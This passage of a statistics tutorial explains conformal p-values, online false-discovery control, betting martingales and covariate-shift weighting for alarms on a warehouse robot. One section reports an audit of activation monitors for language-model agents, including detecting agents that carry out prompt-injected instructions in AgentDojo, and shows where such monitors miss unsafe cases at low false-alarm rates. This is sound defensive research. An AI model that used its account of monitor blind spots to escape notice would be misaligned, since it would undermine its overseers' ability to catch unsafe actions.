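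where a share with a zero or negative index counts as zero. The table uses α = 0.1, w₀ = 0.05, invented p-values and shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, or 1/(t(t + 1)) in general.

| Episode | p-value | Limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.025 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.008 | No |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.004 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.028 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.060 | No |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.022 | No |

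The limit for episode 5 is 0.06, the sum of 0.05/30 from the starting budget, 0.05/6 from the first flag and 0.1/2 from the second. The operator flags episode 4 but not episode 2, even though episode 2 has the smaller p-value, because the flag at episode 3 had replenished the budget.

The proof assumes that each inlier's p-value is independent of all the others. Ordinary conformal p-values that share a calibration set don't meet this condition, so an operator with independent episodes should use the calibration-conditional p-values described earlier.

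### Rare outliers and dependent p-values

The limits keep shrinking until the operator flags an episode. After 1,000 episodes without a flag, the limit in the example is about 0.00000005, and a conformal p-value can't get that low without about 20 million calibration episodes. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Shares that shrink more slowly only delay it, because shares that add up to 1 must eventually approach zero. SAFFRON, an online counterpart of Storey's correction, has the same problem. Rebjock and colleagues find that it improves on LORD mainly when more than half of the cases are outliers, but outliers usually make up less than 1% of a monitored stream.

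Their remedy is to multiply each flag's weight in the FDR by a factor d, say 0.99, with every later episode. They also add a constant η to the weighted number of flags, so that the ratio is defined when there have been no flags. The limit then never falls below αη(1 − d). With α = 0.1, η = 1 and d = 0.99, this minimum is 0.001, which ordinary conformal p-values can reach with 999 calibration episodes.

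However, the new guarantee can hold even when most flags are false. With a limit of at least 0.001, a healthy robot raises at least ten false alarms in 10,000 episodes on average. If only one of those episodes is an outlier, about nine flags in ten are false. The faded FDR still stays below 10%, because most of the time there has been no recent flag, and the share of false alarms then counts as nearly zero.

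In simulated streams of 20,000 cases, the fading rules kept detecting outliers when these were as rare as one in 10,000, while the ordinary rules detected almost none. The fading rules also produced a larger share of false alarms over the whole stream. Rebjock and colleagues compared their rules with a fixed threshold on the p-value and found a similar trade-off between detections and false alarms. Unlike the fixed threshold, the fading rules let the operator choose the target in advance without labelled outliers.

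The method for serial dependence assumes that each p-value depends on at most the previous L. A flag still raises the limits for later p-values, but only after L steps. This controls a modified FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by η plus the expected number of flags, with older flags counting less in both numbers. The method doesn't help when the p-values share a calibration set, because they then stay dependent however far apart they are. A correction exists for any kind of dependence, but it divides the limit at step T by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is almost 10 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing.

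Their test on real server data didn't meet even the weaker assumption. They computed p-values from a simple forecast that ignored dependence, and used the smallest p-value among many measurements at each moment, which makes the p-values too small. Neither the ordinary nor the fading rules controlled the ordinary FDR precisely, but both kept the faded FDR much closer to the target. About 4% of the moments were anomalous, so the test also didn't show how the rules perform when outliers are very rare.

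Gang, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*, had already proposed another way to avoid alpha-death. Their method estimates the probability that each case is normal and keeps the average of this probability over all flagged cases at or below α. At α = 0.1, flagging a case with a probability of 0.02 leaves a margin of 0.08, so a later case with a probability of up to 0.18 can be flagged. A case with a probability below 0.1 can always be flagged. But these probabilities depend on how common outliers are and how their scores are distributed, and conformal p-values can be computed without knowing either.

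Hennhöfer and colleagues noted in 2026 that online rules are more conservative in practice than batch testing, because their decisions can't depend on future p-values. An operator who can wait until the end of the week will usually find more outliers by running BH on the week's episodes.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A conformal test martingale measures the evidence that the stream as a whole has changed. Imagine a bettor who starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on every episode. Before each episode, the bettor chooses a betting function h, which is never negative and averages 1 when the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. After the episode, the capital is multiplied by h(p), where p is the episode's p-value. If the stream hasn't changed, no strategy makes a profit on average, so a large capital is evidence of change.

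A simple choice is h(p) = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so three in a row take it from 1 to 125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The alarm rests on Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If $M_n$ is the capital after n episodes and the null hypothesis is true, then for any c above 1,

$$P(M_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

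To see why, suppose many bettors play, and each stops as soon as their capital reaches 100. The game is fair, so their average capital can't exceed 1. Every bettor who stopped has at least 100, so at most one in 100 can have stopped. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the robot runs and however often they check.

Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced conformal test martingales in 2003, and *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applied them to detecting when a stream changes. The betting function determines which changes they detect quickly. With the function 0.5/√p, a single p-value of 0.0001 multiplies the capital by 50, so one very odd episode can account for most of the growth. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues use a more cautious strategy,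 the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital between a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, and moves 1% of the capital between them at every step. The capital can grow by at most half per episode, so it takes at least 12 episodes to go from 1 to 100. A bettor can also learn the betting function from earlier p-values, and *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) compares this approach with fixed functions.

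### Why the p-values must be computed online

The game is fair only if each p-value is uniform whatever the earlier p-values were. Online conformal p-values have this property. To compute them, the operator uses the earlier formula with randomised tie-breaking, but compares each new score with all earlier scores, including those from earlier monitored episodes. If the episodes are exchangeable and the detector is frozen, these p-values are independent and uniform. This is because the rank of the newest score among the first n is independent of the order in which the earlier scores arrived, and that order determines the earlier p-values.

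P-values from one fixed calibration set are dependent, so betting on them doesn't give an exact martingale. About one operator in ten who keeps reusing 99 calibration episodes will have a set that gives at least 8% of normal episodes a p-value of 0.05 or less. Suppose a bettor multiplies the capital by 1.6 after each such p-value and by 0.968 after any other. This bet would be fair at a rate of 5%, but at 8% the capital typically reaches 100 after about 570 normal episodes. Nobody knows in advance which bet will make the capital grow, but a strategy that adapts to earlier p-values can find it. The alarm is then caused by an unrepresentative calibration set, not by a change in the robot.

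This condition is easy to miss. Hennhöfer and colleagues give a code example that computes p-values from a fixed calibration set and raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100. They note elsewhere that Ville's bound requires fair bets at every step, and they call their fixed-set results illustrative.

Without random tie-breaking, tied scores get p-values that are too large, so a bet on large p-values would gain wealth even when the robot is healthy. A bet whose payoff only falls as p rises, such as 0.5/√p, would just lose some power.

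Online p-values become less sensitive to a change over time, because the new episodes join the comparison set and make later ones look less unusual. In one experiment by Vovk and colleagues, the capital stopped growing after several hundred cases from a new distribution, because such cases no longer looked unusual. A slow change may never produce much evidence.

### Restarts and the time between false alarms

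On a healthy robot, the average capital stays at 1 only because it grows very large in a few runs. In a typical run with the betting function 0.5/√p, it shrinks by about 18% per episode, to about 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 episodes. If the gripper then wears out, the capital first has to recover all of this loss.

One remedy is to measure only the growth since the most favourable starting point. This procedure, CUSUM, dates from 1954. Its statistic is

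$$C_n = h(p_n)\times\max(C_{n-1},\,1),\qquad C_0=0.$$

A related procedure, Shiryaev-Roberts, brings in a new bettor with a capital of 1 before every episode and adds up everyone's capital:

$$R_n = h(p_n)\times(R_{n-1}+1),\qquad R_0=0.$$

After three p-values of 0.01, CUSUM stands at 125 and Shiryaev-Roberts at 155. The alarm sounds when the statistic reaches c.

The guarantee is now that the average time until a false alarm is at least c episodes. By episode n, the bettors have brought in n units between them, and under the null hypothesis their combined holdings also average n. Shiryaev-Roberts sounds the alarm only when those holdings reach at least c, so on average a false alarm takes at least c episodes. CUSUM never sounds before Shiryaev-Roberts at the same threshold, so its average is also at least c.

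A threshold of 100 thus means at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm in the original procedure, but with Shiryaev-Roberts it could mean a false alarm about every 100 episodes. The time to a false alarm also varies widely around the average. In simulations of Shiryaev-Roberts with c = 1,000,000, Vovk and colleagues found an average time of 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the false alarms came before 320,000. The times were roughly exponentially distributed, so with a threshold of 10,000 and 1,000 episodes a week, an operator could have nearly a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first week.

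The nonconform package offers a restart mixture, which keeps the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm. One way to build it is to divide the starting capital among bettors who begin at different episodes, for instance in the shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 used above. The table compares the procedures when the gripper wears out after 1,000 normal episodes and the p-values then spread between 0 and 0.25. The delays are rough calculations for the bet 0.5/√p.

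| Procedure | Guarantee under the null hypothesis | Typical delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain martingale, alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 400 episodes or more, possibly no alarm |
| Restart mixture, alarm at 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | About 40 episodes |
| CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 | At least 10,000 episodes on average until a false alarm | About 20 episodes |

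An operator who plans to recalibrate on a fixed date can also limit the chance of a false alarm before then. Online p-values behave like random numbers under the null hypothesis, so the operator can find a suitable threshold by simulating the statistic, without any data from the robot. For the Simple Jumper over a million observations, Vovk and colleagues found that a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1%. A threshold equal to four times the number of observations so far also keeps it below 1%, and detects changes faster during the first 100,000 observations.

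Vovk and colleagues measured detection delays on a stream that switched from white wines to red. They trained a model to predict the quality of white wines, then ran the Simple Jumper on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. The alarm thresholds were 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev-Roberts.

| Score | Plain martingale, median delay | CUSUM, median delay | Shiryaev-Roberts, median delay |
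|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error of a neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Absolute error of a support-vector model | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of procedure. When the score was the support-vector model's absolute error, at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm. The plain martingale performed about as well as CUSUM because the change came early. The Simple Jumper's capital typically falls only to about 0.02 over 1,000 normal observations, so it had to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100. That is not far from the 10,000-fold growth that CUSUM required.

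### Episodes, not steps

These guarantees assume exchangeability, so a martingale over raw steps can detect ordinary serial dependence. Suppose again that 5 of every 100 steps are gripping steps, and that these always score higher than the rest. In a long online record, the five p-values of a normal grip lie between 0 and 0.05, and the bet 0.5/√p typically multiplies the capital by about 680 during the grip. A CUSUM alarm with a threshold of 100 therefore goes off in almost every episode. The alarm correctly indicates that the steps are not exchangeable, which the operator already knew.

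Episode scores are a safer input. If each episode starts afresh, the maximum scores stay exchangeable until the robot or its surroundings change, which is what the operator wants to detect. If parcels arrive in a meaningful order within a day, the operator can shuffle each day's scores before betting on them. Vovk and colleagues recommend this shuffling within batches to avoid irrelevant alarms. Shuffling delays an alarm by up to a day and doesn't remove differences between days.

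When the operator stops an episode early, its true maximum is unknown. If the operator chose the stopping threshold using separate episodes, they can replace every maximum above the threshold with the threshold, in both old and new episodes. These episodes then tie, and breaking the ties at random gives them valid p-values.

A CUSUM can also run over the steps within an episode if its threshold comes from whole episodes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) does this for language-model agents. The statistic adds up a simple model's prediction errors across steps, and the threshold is a high percentile of the maximum it reaches in each healthy episode. When an alarm calibrated on Qwen 2.5 agents was applied to Llama 3.1 agents with the same tasks and tools, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy episodes and separated failures from successes no better than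 chance. Recalibrating on Llama episodes restored much of its accuracy.

A martingale across episodes could have revealed this problem quickly, without anyone knowing which episodes had failed. If a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy episodes flags 75% of them, a martingale using the bet 0.5/√p typically reaches 100 after about half a dozen episodes.

### Adapting to mild changes

An ordinary conformal martingale also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new mix of parcel sizes that the robot handles well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm for severe ones. The method monitors a model that predicts a label from an input, such as a patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record. Its main martingale uses the size of the prediction error.

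A second martingale is computed only from the inputs, using their distance from familiar ones. When it crosses a threshold, the main martingale switches to weighted p-values, in which earlier cases that resemble the new inputs count for more. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones supplies the weights. If the reweighted old cases account for the new errors, the p-values stay close to uniform and the capital doesn't grow. Otherwise, the main martingale raises an alarm.

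If both martingales react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old ones, but if only the main one reacts, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was needed. The ordinary martingale raised one, but WATCH did not. In a test on photographs, they brightened some of the new images. WATCH raised no alarm at the two milder levels of change, but did at the most severe, when only 30% of the images were unaltered. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even at the mildest level.

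Adapting hardly slowed the detection of harmful changes. The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm when the relationship between inputs and labels changed. The comparison method tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction range. All three methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking prediction ranges |
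|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The change came only 100 cases after monitoring began, before the martingales had lost much capital. Using the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with an average of at least 20,000 cases between false alarms, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 cases to detect the change. The best comparison method with the same kind of guarantee took 111, 154 and 193, so WATCH's advantage was much smaller.

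Prinster and colleagues have since corrected the theory. In earlier versions, they claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution, as long as the weights are right. The revised version adds the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. In their three-case counterexample, each p-value is uniform, but a bettor who sees a low second p-value can bet on the third and gain 8.3% on average. They found the gap when they used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. The correction doesn't affect the experiments because WATCH tests a null hypothesis that already satisfies the new condition.

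Once the WATCH program starts adapting, it keeps its calibration set fixed to save computing time, so the later p-values may be dependent. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem then directly covers only the first p-value after adaptation begins. The guarantee would hold with a fresh calibration set for every case, or with one so large that it matches the true distribution. In practice, WATCH's guarantee is therefore approximate, and it also depends on the estimated weights. In one simulated example, WATCH raised an alarm for a harmless change when the weights came from a classifier too simple to learn them, but not when they came from a neural network.

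WATCH needs the true label after each prediction, and Prinster and colleagues leave AI agents to future work. The parcel robot's operator could adapt the idea by treating parcel size as the input and an episode's maximum score as the label. A worn gripper would then raise an alarm, but an increase in large parcels would not if large parcels had always produced similar scores. A change that WATCH classes as mild can still do harm. If the robot has always dropped large parcels more often than small ones, a week of mostly large parcels brings many more failures, and WATCH may not raise an alarm.

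## Checking the guarantee and correcting for changed conditions

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if new normal episodes come from the same source as the calibration episodes. No theorem can establish this for a particular warehouse, so the operator has to check it:

1. Name the unit that pays for an alarm.
2. Count the independent units.
3. Run the finished alarm on fresh normal episodes.
4. Report an interval for the false-alarm rate, not just the rate itself.

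The unit for calibration and testing depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm stops the arm, the unit is an episode. If the arm makes up to ten attempts at a parcel, and someone reviews the parcel when any attempt sets off the alarm, the unit is the parcel. The operator then has to calibrate and test on the highest score over all of a parcel's attempts.

Data often contain far fewer independent units than rows, because steps within a run depend on one another and runs that share a parcel or task are also related. Sixty runs with the same parcel mostly show how the alarm behaves on that parcel. Gao's test of a web agent had 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but only 28 task templates included a safe run for measuring false alarms.

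Checking the false-alarm rate requires fresh episodes, because the calibration episodes give the same result however the alarm behaves on new ones. If the threshold is the fifth-highest of 99 calibration scores and there are no ties, exactly four calibration episodes score above it. The fresh episodes should come from current conditions, and someone has to confirm that each one is normal, including those that raised no alarm. If the operator changes the threshold after seeing the result, they need another fresh set.

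If the true false-alarm rate is r, the probability of no alarms in 60 independent normal episodes is (1 − r)⁶⁰. This probability is 5% when r is about 4.9%. Observing no alarms therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.9%, which barely supports a claim that the rate is at most 5%. Three alarms in 60 episodes is a rate of 5%, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%. With 30 alarms in 600 episodes, it runs from 3.4% to 7.1%. Both two-sided intervals are Clopper-Pearson. They exclude a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%.

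Zero false alarms can also mean that the alarm cannot go off, for example because the calibration set is too small for the chosen level. The operator should therefore run the alarm on recorded failures as well.

### Uneven false-alarm rates

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose 90% of the parcels are light and 10% are heavy, and heavy parcels tend to get higher scores. The alarm might flag 1% of normal runs with light parcels and 41% of those with heavy ones. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, which meets the guarantee, but the alarm is nearly useless for heavy parcels. Its threshold is also higher than a 5% rate requires for light parcels, so it may miss faults there.

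In a test with 600 normal episodes, this would produce about 5 alarms among 540 light parcels and 25 among 60 heavy ones. The interval for the heavy parcels' false-alarm rate would run from 29% to 55%, so counting them separately would reveal the problem. The operator should choose the groups before looking at the results, because if they compare enough groups, some will look bad by chance.

Calibrating separately for heavy parcels solves the problem if the operator has enough data. But a calibration set of 99 runs would contain only about ten heavy parcels, too few for a 5% alarm.

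### An audit of monitors for language-model agents

Gao ran checks like these on activation monitors, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal numerical state. The audit covered four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes inputs. In LASR, it predicted whether a model would refuse a request. In AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a tool's output), it predicted whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether a web agent would fail its task.

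The audit set each threshold with the calibration-conditional rule at 95% confidence, then applied it once to test data. In the table, "joint" monitors combine activations with a text-based monitor, which reads only the visible conversation. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks unsafe cases above safe ones.

| Setting and monitor | Calibration units | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
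|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, text-based | 100 | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
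| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token activation | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This is possible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an alarm uses only the top of the ranking. If 6% of safe cases score above every unsafe case and the other 94% score below every unsafe case, the AUROC is 0.94, but an alarm limited to 5% false alarms detects nothing.

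The gap also arose partly because the AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while the alarm rates are for cases of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts towards the false-alarm rate if it includes a safe attempt, and towards the detection rate if it includes an unsafe one. The threshold has to exceed the highest score among the safe attempts in most of these cases, which is harder than exceeding the score of a typical safe attempt.

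At the 10% setting, three of the AgentDojo monitors had false-alarm rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. The last-token monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (interval 10.6% to 29.3%). The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should produce about four false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%, even after allowing for chance variation in the calibration set. The two groups of cases therefore probably differed in some way, although they used the same agent, code and monitor.

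The web-agent setting had 23 calibration units, fewer than the 29 that a 10% threshold requires at this confidence level, so the procedure set no alarm. Reporting a false-alarm rate of zero for this setting would have been misleading.

AgentDojo's test cases came from four groups of tasks. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks (two of 14 cases), compared with 2.7% overall. With so few cases, the Slack result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 43%.

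Activations were still useful in the first two settings. At the 5% setting on Models Under Pressure, the joint monitor detected 64% of high-stakes inputs, compared with 38% for the text-based monitor. In an exploratory test on LASR, training a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% setting, however, it raised detection from 78% to 81% and lowered false alarms from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

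The audit's samples were small. AgentDojo had 38 unsafe cases, two fewer than the minimum fixed in advance. None were detected, but with so few cases the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%. Both agent settings used a single model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and AgentDojo included only one kind of attack. The first two settings were retrospective. Of the 969 requests in the LASR test, 207 had also appeared in the training data, though results on the 762 new ones were similar.

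The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. When Gao recalibrated separately for each of the ten attempts, the text-based monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%. The audit shows that a high AUROC is not enough evidence for a usable alarm, but it can't show how often activation monitors fail in practice because the four settings are not a random sample of tasks.

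### Weighting for a changed mix of inputs

Suppose a new client raises the share of heavy parcels from 10% to 50%. The arm handles both kinds as well as before, and the false-alarm rates stay at 1% for light parcels and 41% for heavy ones, but the overall rate rises from 5% to 21%.

This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of some known input features changes but the distribution of everything else, given those features, stays the same. If the operator knows how the mix has changed, they can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration runs of the kinds that are now more common. A run with features x gets weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of x in the calibration data and q(x) is its density among new normal runs. The weight is 0.5/0.9 for a light parcel and 0.5/0.1 for a heavy one. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the operator can use 1 and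 9.

To see why this works, put a new normal run together with the n calibration runs and ignore which one is new. If it is run i, the features of the whole set have density

$$q(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j)=w(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n+1}p(x_j).$$

The product on the right and the density of the scores given the features are the same for every i, so the chance that run i is the new one is its weight divided by the total weight. With equal weights, this chance is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary rank argument.

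The weighted conformal p-value is the share of the weight that belongs to runs scoring at least as high as the new one, including the new run itself:

$$p=\frac{w(X_{n+1})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{w(X_{n+1})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)}.$$

The runs that would get a p-value of at most α are the highest-scoring ones, and their share of the total weight is at most α. The new run is one of them with probability equal to that share, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) uses a version of the p-value with random tie-breaking. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) shows that this version is exactly uniform for an inlier.

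For example, suppose the calibration set contains 90 runs with light parcels and 9 with heavy ones. Two light and two heavy calibration runs score at least as high as a new run with a heavy parcel. The new run's ordinary p-value is 5/100 = 0.05, low enough to flag it at the 5% level. With a weight of 9 for each heavy run and 1 for each light run, its weighted p-value is (9 + 2 + 18)/(9 + 90 + 81) ≈ 0.16, so the operator doesn't flag it.

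The operator often has to estimate the weights, as WATCH does with a classifier, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### Overlap and uneven weights

Every kind of normal input that now occurs must have been able to appear in the calibration data. If the robot never handled parcels above 10 kg during calibration, no weighting of that data can reveal how such parcels normally score. A classifier may still produce weights that give plausible p-values, so the operator should check directly for inputs outside the calibration range.

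Even with overlap, uneven weights leave less information. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 90 light and 9 heavy parcels, the effective size is 171²/819, so the 99 runs are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted ones. If heavy parcels had made up only 1% of the calibration mix and now made up half, each would count 99 times as much as a light one, and a calibration set of 98 light parcels and one heavy parcel would have an effective size of about 4.

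Large weights also raise the smallest possible p-value, because the new run's own weight is part of the numerator. In the first example, a heavy parcel can't get a p-value below 9/180 = 0.05, however strange the run is. In the second, the minimum is 99/296, or about 0.33, so the alarm can never go off for a heavy parcel. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) calls this lower limit "resolution collapse". Random tie-breaking allows smaller p-values, but decisions then depend more on the random draw, and power can still be low.

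For a shift this large, collecting new calibration runs is usually better. Weights are most useful for moderate shifts, or while the operator waits for enough new data.

### Weighted p-values and the false discovery rate

The usual proof that BH controls the FDR requires positive dependence between p-values, which weights can destroy. With equal weights, higher calibration scores never lower a new run's p-value. But when weights differ, replacing a light parcel in the calibration set with a heavy one at the same score moves p-values in opposite directions. New runs with lower scores get larger p-values because more weight lies above them, while new runs with higher scores get smaller p-values because only the denominator has grown.

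BH kept the FDR below its target in all of Jin and Candès's experiments, but they couldn't say whether it always would. Lim has since found counterexamples by exact calculation. In one with 80 calibration cases, eight new cases and a target of 10%, the FDR is 11.4%. The task in this example is to select cases with promising unknown outcomes rather than to detect outliers, and one case can have 137 times the weight of another. In a second example, every new case is an inlier and the FDR is 80.02%, against a target of 80%.

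For practical use, Lim offers a rule of thumb for the excess. If B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, n the number of calibration cases, m the number of new cases and α the target, then

$$\frac{\text{FDR}}{\alpha}-1\le 0.17\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{n\alpha}}.$$

With B = 9 and 999 calibration runs, 100 new runs and a 10% target, this rule allows an FDR of about 15%. The rule has not been proved, but it covers the worst cases that a computer search found when B was at most a tenth of n. The proved bound is about ten times looser. Guaranteeing an FDR of at most 13% for a batch of 100 with a 10% target requires about 38,000 calibration cases per unit of B.

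Jin and Candès's procedure, weighted conformalized selection, controls the FDR exactly when the weights are correct. Like the conditional calibration described earlier, it runs BH once for each of the m new runs:

1. For new run j, recompute the p-values of all the other new runs as if run j were one more calibration run.
2. Set run j's own p-value to zero, apply BH to the whole batch and call the number of flags Rⱼ.
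3. Make run j a candidate if its original weighted p-value is at most αRⱼ/m.
4. After doing this for every run, find the largest r for which at least r candidates have Rⱼ ≤ r, and flag those candidates.

The recomputed p-values treat run j and the calibration runs alike, so they contain no information about which of these runs is new. Given the unordered set of these runs, Rⱼ is independent of run j's own p-value, and an inlier adds at most α/m to the FDR. The last step drops some candidates so that the final number of flags is at least Rⱼ for every flagged run, as the proof requires. A randomized version of this step can keep more candidates.

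The nonconform package switches to this procedure when the user supplies a way to estimate weights. Another option, from *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), is to apply e-BH to weighted e-values. This also controls the FDR and flags almost the same cases.

### Changes that weights can't correct

Reweighting works only if parcels of a given kind still produce the same distribution of scores. If someone moves the camera or updates the robot's policy, the same parcels get different scores, and reweighting old runs can't recover the new distribution. The operator then has to collect new calibration runs.

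Weights also can't correct for a feature that nobody recorded. If the new client's parcels are both heavier and more slippery, weighting by mass alone corrects only part of the shift.

The choice of features also determines what counts as an outlier. Jin and Candès let the distribution of the chosen features change freely and look for outliers only in the rest of the data, given those features. Suppose a failing gripper makes the motor run hot, and motor temperature is one of the features. Hot runs then get more weight as they become more common, so the fault can start to look normal. It is safer to use only features that can change without anything being wrong, such as a parcel's size or weight.

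### Comparing each case with similar ones

Weights can also reduce the differences between subgroups when the overall mix has not changed. *Conditional Testing Based on Localized Conformal p-Values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a localised conformal p-value that compares a new run mainly with calibration runs that have similar features. A heavy parcel's score then counts as unusual only if it is high for a heavy parcel.

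It might seem natural to weight each calibration run by its similarity to the new run. But the new run is always most similar to itself, so it would always have the largest weight, and the rank argument would fail. The method avoids this by drawing a random reference point $\tilde X$ near the new run's features, for example from a bell curve H centred on them. Every run, including the new one, gets a weight based on its distance from that point:

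$$p=\frac{\xi H(X_{n+1},\tilde X)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i,\tilde X)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}}{H(X_{n+1},\tilde X)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i,\tilde X)},$$

where ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. If someone saw the reference point but not which run was new, the chance that it came from run i would be proportional to $H(X_i,\tilde X)$. These are the weights in the formula, so the false-alarm rate is at most α on average.

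Within any fixed region of the features, such as parcels above 5 kg, the false-alarm rate can still exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the bell curve gets narrower. The excess comes from runs near the edge of the region, which the method partly compares with runs outside it. An exact guarantee for every value of the features is impossible with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution.

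A narrow curve leaves few runs in the comparison. With 99 calibration runs, a heavy parcel has only about ten close neighbours, while 999 runs would give it about 100. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that localised p-values can detect fewer outliers than ordinary ones when calibration data are scarce. The results also depend on the curve's width, which is hard to choose.

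Their own method uses local comparisons only to build a better score. For each run, it uses the calibration runs and the new batch to estimate the share of similar runs with lower or equal scores. It then computes an ordinary conformal p-value from these estimates. Because the estimates treat the calibration runs and the run under test alike, the p-values remain valid if the mix of features is unchanged. The proof of BH's guarantee doesn't cover either method, so they use a procedure much like weighted conformalized selection instead.

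### Outliers in the calibration set

Unnoticed failures in a calibration set usually make alarms too rare, because failures tend to have high scores and so raise the threshold. Suppose three of the parcel robot's 99 calibration runs were failures and had the three highest scores. The fifth-highest score overall, which sets the threshold, is then only the second-highest among the 96 normal runs. The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2/97, or about 2.1%, and the alarm misses more failures.

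Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers in the calibration set,

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F),$$

where F is the expected share of these outliers that score at or below the alarm's threshold. If the detector is reasonably good, F is less than 1 − α and the false-alarm rate is below α. In the example F is 0, and the bound gives 2.1%.

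*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that the false-alarm rate could exceed α if the outliers in the calibration set have low scores or if the detector learned from contaminated training data. However, the bound shows that the increase is small if the detector stays frozen and the calibration set is separate. With three outliers that all score low, F is 1 and the limit on the false-alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%. Missed failures are a bigger concern, because a detector trained on a common fault may treat it as normal.

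Cleaning the calibration set by deleting its highest scores can raise the false-alarm rate, because some of those scores may belong to normal runs. If all 99 runs are normal and the operator deletes the top three, the new 5% threshold is the fourth-highest of the remaining 96 scores. This was originally the seventh-highest score, so the false-alarm rate becomes 7%.

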